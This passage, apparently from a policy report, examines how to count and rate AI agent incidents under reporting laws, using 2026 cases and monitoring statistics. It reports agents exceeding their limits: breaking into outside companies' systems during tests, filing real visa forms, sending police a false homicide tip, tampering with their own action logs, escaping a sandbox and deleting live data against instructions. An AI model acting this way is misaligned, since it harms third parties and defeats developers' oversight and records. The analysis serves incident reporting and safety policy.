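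In September, Anthropic withdrew the July interpretation and acknowledged that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. The strongest evidence against that interpretation came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action separately, without the preceding context. They judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such a sign in only about 1% of its actions. In replays, making it more obvious that the internet was real also did little to change the model's behavior. It abandoned its original plan only after being told explicitly that it had reached a live system.

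Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated it as within the scope of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the transcript and interrupted it to ask whether the model had authorization. The model answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted the authorization, it always acknowledged that its actions were not permitted.

This affects how a coding scheme would classify the incidents. A coder with an "environment fault" label might have found no agent misbehavior in the six runs using the July report, but could have found six cases in September, even though the agents' actions were the same. A scheme like METR's, which requires the agent to overreach knowingly, would still leave the Mythos 5 run in dispute, because Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The count is much more stable if the class is "the agent entered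 an outside organization's system without that organization's permission", because all seven runs meet that description under either interpretation.

The apparent trend between models also became less certain. In the July report, the internal research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop after recognizing a real target. The report said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned against firm conclusions. When Anthropic later replayed the end of that transcript, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

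### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers less severe events in four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement to access data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. A Korean developer forum's summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says most cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", where the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The cases described in detail arose in tasks unrelated to hacking, such as web searches and scientific analysis.

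The four categories classify conduct, so they help define the numerator of a base rate, but they don't determine how many incidents there were. The two best-known examples involve forms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests produced 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. None had been processed when reviewers discovered them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load.

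In the other example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police on July 18 a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the task, which was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

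| Unit | Visa applications | Police tip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form submitted | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Run | 2 to 20 | 1 | 3 to 21 |
| Agency affected | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Apparent cause | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Known serious harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The range for runs assumes that no run lasted from May to August, but it allows for the possibility that a single run submitted several applications. If every application came from its own run and the agents passed nothing to each other, a rule that links events only through messages, credentials and files would give 20 visa incidents, while a rule based on common cause would give one. For a base rate, the most useful numerator is the number of runs that submitted an application, with a label showing which ones had the same fault.

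The relevant denominator is the number of runs in which the practice site failed to load and the agent could reach the real one. If each application came from a different run, the agents went to the real site 80% of the time if there were 25 such runs, but only 1% of the time if there were 2,000. Dividing by all of Anthropic's test runs would mostly measure how reliably the practice site loaded.

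The police tip also exceeded the agent's authorization less clearly than the break-ins did. The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A coder who relies only on the written instructions could decide that the tip was allowed, while one who considers what the people running the test would have wanted would call it misbehavior, since they presumably did not want to send homicide detectives a false lead. The inclusion rule has to specify which standard to apply.

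At least two of these events, the visa application in May and the tip in July, happened before the September report. Anthropic wrote in that report that its wide scan had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", so the total of seven runs depends on a severity threshold. If the 21 forms came from 21 separate runs, all among the 481 million transcripts, including those runs would raise the rate from 1.5 to 5.8 per 100 million.

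### Monitoring rates and their units

Anthropic also publishes monitoring rates in its system cards. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes the rates in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. The rates are per completion, which is a single response by the model, and an agent can produce hundreds of completions in one run. The table compares these rates with a test result from the same card and with the rates Anthropic found when it searched training data for biased reasoning.

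| Behavior | Model | Rate | Unit or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumventing a restriction | Mythos Preview | Below 0.01% | Completions |
| Giving a helper agent excess permissions | Mythos Preview | Below 0.01% | Completions |
| Unauthorized data transfer | Mythos Preview | Below 0.0002% | Completions |
| Clear dishonesty | Mythos Preview | Below 0.0002% | Completions |
| Destructive behavior in coding | Mythos Preview | 18% to 25% | Tests with a prefilled start |
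| Arguing its way around a constraint | Mythos 5 | 1.7% to 3.4% | Training episodes |
| Misbehaving because the setting is "simulated" | Mythos 5 | 0.025% | Training episodes |

In tests with a prefilled start, testers write the beginning of the transcript to see whether the model continues from there. Every test therefore gives the model an opportunity to misbehave, and the 18% to 25% is a rate per opportunity. The monitoring rates also count completions that gave no such opportunity, so the two kinds of rate can differ a thousandfold for the same model without contradicting each other.

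Converting a rate per completion to a rate per run requires knowing how many completions a run contains. At 1 event per 10,000 completions and 200 completions per run, about 2% of runs would include at least one event if the events were independent. If the events clustered within runs, fewer runs would be affected. The published figures are also upper limits, so a rate that rose from 0.001% to 0.009% between two models would appear as "below 0.01%" for both.

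The training figures depend on which tasks the model practiced. Anthropic found the "simulated" cases concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks whose flaws made the intended solution unavailable, and the mix of tasks differs between models. The rates also come from automated classifiers, and false positives matter most for the rarest behavior. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 clean episode in 5,000, those errors would account for four-fifths of the 0.025% rate but would barely affect the rates of 1.7% to 3.4%.

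## Near misses and internal events in reporting rules

Anthropic decided for itself which incidents and monitoring rates to publish. Laws that make every developer report the same kinds of events could produce more comparable counts. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require reporting, but California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack on Hugging Face, and the laws leave out almost all near misses.

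### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident". As Sidhu and colleagues explain, an event qualifies if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption
- someone breaches an obligation under EU law that protects fundamental rights
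- property or the environment suffers serious harm

Like the OECD's definition of an incident, the definition mostly requires actual harm, so a case where an agent nearly shut down a power grid would not qualify. Breaches of fundamental rights may be a partial exception, because breaking the obligation can be enough even if nobody can point to a further loss.

For high-risk AI systems, Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for harm to infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for any other harm. Companies must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before companies have to report it.

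California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement it, describes its purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. The law covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with very large amounts of computation. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of four things:

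1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that define it), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

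Only the rule on deception can cover an event before anyone suffers harm, and it depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as evading the control of its developer or user.

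Because the legal threshold applies to a "single incident", whether damage meets it depends on how incidents are counted. Suppose that agents running on one model wipe out data at 2,000 companies, at a cost of $1 million each. The total damage of $2 billion meets the threshold if this counts as one incident, but not if it counts as 2,000 incidents, since each would be far below the threshold.

A California developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, starts both periods when the developer discovers the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic detected it only in late September. Under a rule like California's, a developer that rarely reads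 its logs can report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

New York's RAISE Act originally tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition. This makes the two states' counts comparable, but adding them together could count the same event twice. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a law that deals with incident reporting.

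### The federal definition

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted visa applications on a real government website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

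NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" (SI) for what most people call advanced AI. It defines an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but must serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action.

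This definition is close to the one used here for agent misbehavior, and it also excludes misuse and attacks. It covers development, evaluation and ordinary use, even when no one outside the company is affected. An agent that exploits a mistake in the setup can still cause a control incident, so Anthropic's original view that its cybersecurity incidents were closer to an operational failure would not have excluded them.

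The agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The visa applications would probably count as an incident rather than a near miss, even though nobody processed them, because the agents had already left the practice environment.

The word "significant" is open to interpretation because the agencies list a scale for incident severity as future work and advise each organization to set its own criteria in the meantime. Two developers could therefore follow the same practices and get very different counts from the same logs.

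### The Hugging Face attack under each rule

At a hearing on August 10, an official from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". According to Mission Local, which reported the remark, the office also said the law wasn't meant to require a report each time a cybersecurity incident involves an AI company. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

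The attack didn't kill or injure anyone and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so deception was the only plausible ground for reporting it. OpenAI's agents did tamper with the record of their own actions in at least 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators searched.

California's AI law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion doesn't seem to cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the question is whether the tampering showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials could reasonably disagree about that because the law gives no way to measure it.

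OpenAI notified authorities in the EU about the attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organization GovAI. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

A regulator can also know about an incident without having a formal report to count. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on its "RubyGems" incident, named after a software repository for the Ruby programming language. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies, although lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such attacks (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under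 human direction’*, citing Euronews).

Under the federal definition, the attack was clearly a control incident. Because an occurrence can involve "one or more" agents, the actions of 700 attackers could count as a single incident. The definition leaves unclear whether the attacks on OpenAI's own systems in the same weeks were part of the same incident.

### How aviation collects near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does this for AI.

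The best-known example of near-miss reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report close calls and mistakes. NASA removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't get this protection.

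Several people may report the same event. If two planes come too close, both crews and the controller might write to NASA. Its analysts match their reports and combine them into one database record, so there are more reports than events. A similar system for agents would have to match reports from the user, the developer and the owner of the affected website. Matching is much harder when the owner sees only an anonymous program filling in a form. GovAI's proposal to require more reliable attribution of agents would help.

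NASA warns that its records can't show how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, nobody verifies most of the accounts, and some groups know about the system or trust it more than others. A rise in reports about one airport may mean the airport became more dangerous or its controllers attended a safety talk. NASA can infer only a minimum. If 50 records describe a problem, it happened about 50 times or more.

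Aviation regulators know how many flights take place, but dividing voluntary reports by flights gives only the rate of reporting. AI developers have an advantage over NASA because they can search the logs of every run instead of waiting for someone to send in a report.

### Are near misses a guide to accidents?

Near misses can help estimate a base rate of harm only if their relationship to harm is known. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. If this ratio were stable, a factory could estimate its risk of rare serious accidents by counting the common harmless ones. For example, a factory with 600 harmless accidents a year could expect about two major injuries.

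The idea is that near misses and accidents have the same causes and occur in a fixed ratio. The first claim has better support. In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared the causes of near misses and accidents on British railways and found most types of cause in similar proportions in both. They also warned against confusing the two claims, because evidence for a ratio isn't evidence for common causes.

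The fixed ratio has much less support. Heinrich's original records don't survive, so nobody can check how he classified them. Frank Bird analyzed a much larger set of reports in 1969 and found 600 near misses for each serious injury, partly because he used different categories. The ratio also depends on the hazard, since a fall from a roof is far more likely to kill someone than a fall on a wet floor.

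Relying on the ratio can also be dangerous. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Investigators found that the company had treated a low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety, but preventing slips and cuts does little to prevent explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it reduced how often its agents read more files than they should and assumed that large attacks had become rarer too.

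Even if near misses and harmful incidents have the same causes, the ratio between them can change. If more people kept backups, the ratio of harmless deletions to harmful ones would rise, though agents would be deleting files for the same reasons as before.

### A ladder of outcomes

It would be more useful to record how far each unauthorized act got. For agents, four outcomes cover most cases:

- **Attempted:** the agent tried, but the attempt failed by itself or the agent gave up.
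- **Blocked:** a safeguard stopped the agent, such as a permission check or a user who refused approval.
- **Reached a real system:** the act took effect outside the agent's permitted scope, but nobody suffered a loss.
- **Caused harm:** a person or organization suffered a real consequence.

A report that counts by run records each run once, at the highest level it reached. If a password check blocks an agent five times before the agent gets in, the run counts once under "reached a real system" and not at all under "blocked".

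An invented example shows why each rung needs its own count. In a million runs, agents make 1,000 unauthorized attempts. One in ten fails on its own, and the safeguard blocks two-thirds of the rest. One in ten of the attempts that get through causes harm. The developer then improves the safeguard to block 90%. In the last column, the developer has also released a new model that misbehaves twice as often.

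| Outcome | Old safeguard | Better safeguard | Better safeguard, worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Blocked | 600 | 810 | 1,620 |
| Reached a real system | 270 | 81 | 162 |
| Caused harm | 30 | 9 | 18 |
| All attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

With the better safeguard, harm falls by 70% and blocked attempts rise by 35%, even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed. A regulator would think the agents had improved if it saw only the harms, or gotten worse if it saw only the blocked attempts.

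The last column is more worrying because the model has become twice as likely to misbehave, yet harm is still 40% lower than at the start. Under a law based on harm, this would count as progress. If an agent then found a way around the safeguard, as OpenAI's agents repeatedly did, the extra attempts would no longer be harmless. A near-miss ratio would also be unstable, since in this example it rises from 32 harmless attempts per harmful one with the old safeguard to 110 with the better one.

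The chance of detection also differs between rungs. A safeguard can log everything it blocks, but someone has to read a transcript to find an attempt that failed on its own. Victims can also miss harm. Two of the organizations that Claude had broken into didn't know until Anthropic told them. An analyst should therefore correct each rung's count for missed cases before adding the counts together.

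The existing rules cover very different parts of the ladder.

| Outcome | EU AI Act | California and New York | Federal voluntary practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | No | Only some deception of the developer | Near miss, if it created a foreseeable risk |
| Blocked | No | Only some deception of the developer | Near miss, or an incident if the agent had already defeated another control |
| Reached a real system | No, except perhaps a breach of fundamental rights | Only some deception of the developer | Incident, if significant |
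| Caused harm | If serious | Mainly death, injury or catastrophe | Incident, if significant |

Some cases are hard to classify. Claude's tip reached the Philadelphia police, whose own system then flagged it as spam. If receiving a false tip isn't itself a harm, "reached a real system" is a better label than "blocked" under the definitions above. A coding scheme would have to specify whether only the developer's and user's safeguards can block an event.

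### Should events in tests count?

GovAI recommends that reporting laws include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since the agents harmed real victims while taking a test. In July, OpenAI also disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to KQED. OpenAI and Anthropic were then the only developers that had publicly disclosed such failures, though KQED cautioned that others might have had them too. By September, Meta had also disclosed incidents.

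There is also a good reason to exclude many tests. Developers build some of them to provoke misbehavior, and a developer that runs more of these tests will find more misbehavior. At the 1.5% rate of escape attempts that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.5 in one such test, 1,000 runs would produce about 15 attempts, and 100,000 would produce 1,500. If developers had to report each attempt to a regulator as an incident, the most careful developer would have the worst record and could improve it most easily by no longer testing.

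Whether a test event counts as an incident should depend on where its effects occur. If it reaches a system outside the test, it should count like any other incident, because the people affected never agreed to take part. Reports should count attempts that stay inside the test separately, and include the number of runs and a description of what the test was designed to provoke. The description matters because a test designed to elicit one kind of misbehavior can elicit another by accident, as OpenAI's hacking test did with the tampered logs.

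California's reporting form must already include a field for whether an incident involved internal use of a model. That field separates incidents inside a company from those among its customers, but it doesn't distinguish a test from an employee's ordinary work.

### The records that coders need

How accurately an incident can be labeled depends on the evidence kept. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents between July and September 2026, and could do so only because it still had the transcripts and could replay them. A regulator with only a short description could not have corrected the July explanation.

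*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes the evidence investigators need. It adapts methods that aviation and other fields use to trace accidents through a chain of causes, and it divides the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

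One incident can involve all three. When Claude deleted William Baude's notes, it might have misunderstood the request (a cognitive error), had access to folders it didn't need (a contextual factor), and run on scaffolding that didn't show which files a command would affect (a system factor). We can't tell from the news reports which of these happened.

To test such explanations, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. The paper separates what developers should include in every report from what they should keep and provide on request. This separation is sensible because logs can contain users' private data and an agent's written reasoning can be too sensitive to publish, which is also why public databases usually lack that reasoning.

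The same records would let someone code an event again under a different scheme. The table lists what each is needed for.

| Record | What a coder could decide |
|---|---|
| The user's request and the agent's standing instructions | Whether the agent had permission |
| Every action, with the tool's response | Which rung the run reached |
| The agent's written reasoning | Whether it appeared to know that it was exceeding its task |
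| Permissions and safeguards at the time | Whether the act was possible, and what blocked it |
| Messages, credentials and files shared between agents | Whether several runs form one incident |
| Model version and dates | Which exposure the event belongs to |

Whether the agent had permission is often the hardest question, because instructions can be vague. The federal practices advise operators to state a task's scope and limits clearly. This is mainly a safety measure, but it would also make two coders more likely to agree. If Claude's instructions had prohibited submitting forms on real websites, nobody would need to debate whether the tip to the police was misbehavior.

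Agents can also falsify the records, as some of OpenAI's did. According to Hoefer, the federal practices therefore call for tamper-resistant logs and a root-cause analysis of each incident. Much of the detail is still missing, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes the views of more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and information sharing as topics for future work.

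### GovAI's proposals and the case for narrow thresholds

GovAI's main criticism of current rules is that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from researchers, government testers, the victims and the AI companies' announcements rather than through mandatory reporting. Even when a developer notifies the EU, the rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other companies. GovAI wants laws to cover near misses and internal events, specify what data developers must preserve, require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, and make developers fix what failed.

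The best argument for narrow thresholds is that they limit the number of reports. If each of the tens of thousands of possible incidents under investigation in September had required its own report within 15 days, California's officials would have had little time left for the serious ones. Narrow thresholds are also easier to apply consistently, since two people are more likely to agree that someone died than that an agent created a "foreseeable risk".

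Broad reporting duties could also discourage honesty. Hoefer notes that a candid report, which explains what failed and when the company knew, would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's deadline starts at discovery, so a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to look for incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) similarly argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbors to protect companies that report early and candidly, much as aviation protects pilots.

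But narrow thresholds produce a number that is easy to misread. From 2027, California must publish a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first report lists none, the official count will be zero for a year in which 700 agents attacked another company. The state's form has fields for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but it isn't required to have one for the number of agents or runs.

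The count could also change for legal reasons. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal law or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least as strict, even if that law or document doesn't require reports to California. If developers switched to a federal system, California's total could fall without incidents becoming rarer. The thresholds may also change. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and in September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

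The law also misses many agents. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators narrowed SB 53 to exclude models below a threshold of computing power. Matias and Zhang object that such thresholds can't account for agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. For example, a small model with permission to delete a company's database can do more damage than a large one that can only read it.

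Regulators could avoid getting either too many reports or almost none by requiring a separate report for each event that reached a real system or caused harm, and only totals for attempts and blocked acts. A developer with 50,000 blocked attempts would submit one table, with the number of runs searched and the method of detection, and keep the logs so that an auditor could recode a sample. California already has a channel for this. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, through the same portal as incident reports (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Adding a count for each type of event to those summaries would be a small change.

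## Defining a class together with its exposure

A regulator can turn counts of attempts, blocked acts and harms into rates only if each count comes with a matching number of opportunities. The easiest way to make them match is to define both at once. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures, so analysts shouldn't treat it as a correction to add later. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template called SORT that puts the numerator and denominator in a single question.

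### The SORT question

SORT stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The analyst uses these to fill in the question "Among S that O, how many R per T?" The subject is whoever or whatever is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to the harm, the risk event is the harm to count, and the timeframe is the observation period. The subject and opportunity define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator.

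An analyst can ask several valid questions about one kind of harm. For deleted files, the question could be what share of coding agent users lose files in a year, or in what share of sessions an agent deletes files. If people start using their agents twice as often, the rate per user will probably rise, while the rate per session may not change.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two consecutive periods. The evidence for each estimate falls into one of four tiers, and the weaker tier determines the confidence in the result.

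| Tier | Method | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Self-driving car crashes reported to the US regulator |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Chatbot conversations about self-harm |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a face recognition error |
| 4 | Abstain | AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms |

Analysts abstain if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. In the cyberattack example, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the whole sector rose by about 40%, and no source counts failed attacks. Abstaining is useful here because readers might otherwise take the drop as good news.

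If the evidence is good enough, the analyst divides harm by exposure in each period and puts the result in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

A question is "unclassifiable" if either trend is too uncertain or too close to flat.

### Uncertainty factors

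The analyst assigns an uncertainty factor, u, to each of the four estimates (harm and exposure in both periods). The true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. For an estimate of 1,000 and a factor of 2, the range is 500 to 2,000. The analyst chooses u by judgment because the framework has no formula for it.

A computer then draws random values for the four quantities many times, and for each draw calculates:

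**change in harm per exposure = (H₂ / H₁) / (E₂ / E₁)**

Here H is harm, E is exposure, and the subscripts mark the two periods. Changes of less than about 5% count as flat. The simulation excludes any harm value below the number of harms already recorded in incident databases. Each category's weight depends on how many draws fall into it, but a final adjustment moves weight to "unclassifiable" when a trend's direction varies across draws.

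### The case study on chatbots and self-harm

The main case study covers conversations in which people in the US seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the AI system encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The study compares 2024 with 2025.

A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two from 2024 each described one person's suicide. The twelve from 2025 implied between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of them concerned individuals, three reported safety tests, and three described broader patterns. Nearly all of the 2025 total comes from two of the records on broader patterns. One is about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other is about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. From 2024 to 2025, the number of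 records rose sixfold and the number of implied harms rose at least 5,000-fold.

The OECD monitor had a similar problem. It returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general stories left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

Since neither database could supply a realistic total, Mengesha and colleagues built one from other sources:

1. They estimated that weekly US users of chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
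2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to all chatbots gave an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. OpenAI had also published test results for how often its models respond badly to difficult conversations of this kind. From these, the researchers assumed a bad response in 60% of conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

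Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by about 44%. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the classifier gave 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and stays flat in the rest. The adjustment uses the difference between 82% and 14%, or 68%, as the total weight for the four categories and assigns the remainder to "unclassifiable". This is a cautious choice, but it means that the weights are not simply shares of the draws, and 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

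A more serious problem is that the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses. When the analyst divides harm by exposure, the number of users and the 0.15% mostly cancel out. This leaves 60% for 2024 and about 33% for 2025, which are averages of OpenAI's test results. The "mitigating" label therefore depends almost entirely on whether those tests represent real conversations, including conversations with other companies' chatbots. The simulation can't show this dependence because it draws harm and exposure independently.

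The paper's self-driving example is stronger because the crash counts and mileage estimates come from different sources. Reported crashes rose from 537 to 1,021 while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The classifier gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

Total harm grew in both examples. A category describes the direction of a trend, so a trend can be labeled "mitigating" even when there are an extra 1.6 million harmful conversations a year.

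### A fully specified agent class

The same approach works for agents. For example, we can count the coding-agent sessions each month in which the agent can write to live data that an explicit instruction protects, and then count how many of those sessions end with the agent having destroyed some of that data.

A session is one continuous exchange between a user and a coding agent, including the work of any helper agents. Live data is data that people or a running service depend on, so a test copy doesn't count. An explicit instruction is a written rule from the user or the user's organization, such as "don't change the production database" or "ask before deleting anything".

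| Part of the definition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Setting | Ordinary use by customers or the developer's staff, with tests in a separate count |
| Inclusion | A command that the agent ran deleted, overwrote or corrupted protected live data |
| Exclusion | The user had permitted the act, an attacker caused it, or something stopped it before any data changed |
| Counting unit | One session, however many files or databases it affected |
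| Outcome | Separate fields for how much data was lost, whether anyone restored it, and whether the agent appeared to know what it was doing |
| Exposure | Sessions in which the agent could write to live data while an instruction protected it |
| Detection | Software compares the data before and after the session, and a person reviews every flagged case |

The exposure includes the instruction because an agent can't violate an instruction that nobody gave. If the denominator were all sessions with write access, the rate would fall whenever fewer users gave one.

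An instruction applies until the user withdraws it, even if the agent has lost track of it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, OpenClaw, that was supposed only to suggest which emails to delete. It condensed its record of the conversation, lost that instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails. If a coding agent lost a rule this way and then destroyed live data, the session would count.

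Detection relies on the state of the data because agents can misreport what they did. Wang, Alam and colleagues follow the same principle when they rebuild reported incidents offline, run current models on them, and use code to check the final state for harm. They also run a control version without the hazard reported as the cause. Five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of those without it.

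Human review is still necessary because a destructive command can be legitimate. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that ran commands to delete database tables on production systems. The developer had just created these temporary tables and planned to rebuild them, so the deletions were authorized and harmless. A search for deletion commands would flag both sessions.

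### Four invented cases

| Session | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| **A.** During a freeze on changes, the agent deletes a live table of customer records. An engineer restores it within an hour. | Yes |
| **B.** The organization prohibits changes to customer data. The agent deletes a temporary table that the user created that morning and asked it to rebuild. | No |
| **C.** The agent must ask before deleting anything. It asks whether to clear "old records", the user agrees, and it deletes unfilled orders along with the old ones. | Yes, but borderline |
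| **D.** The agent must not change live data. It runs the project's tests to check a repair, and the tests empty a live table. | Yes, but borderline |

In case A, the recovery changes the outcome field but not the count. In case B, the session stays in the denominator if the agent could also have written to the customer data.

Whether Case C counts depends on what the user agreed to. One coder might think "old records" includes any order past a certain age, while another might think nobody would knowingly delete orders that customers were still waiting for. A reasonable rule for the coding scheme is that permission covers only what a user would understand from the agent's question. Case C counts under that rule, though two coders could still disagree about what a user would understand.

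Case D resembles Wang, Alam and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit incident. The agent had to fix a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's documentation mentioned that the tests and the live site shared a database, and running the tests wiped 1,206 live records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions, while none of the 15 control sessions lost live data. An agent that makes this mistake may not realize it is deleting anything.

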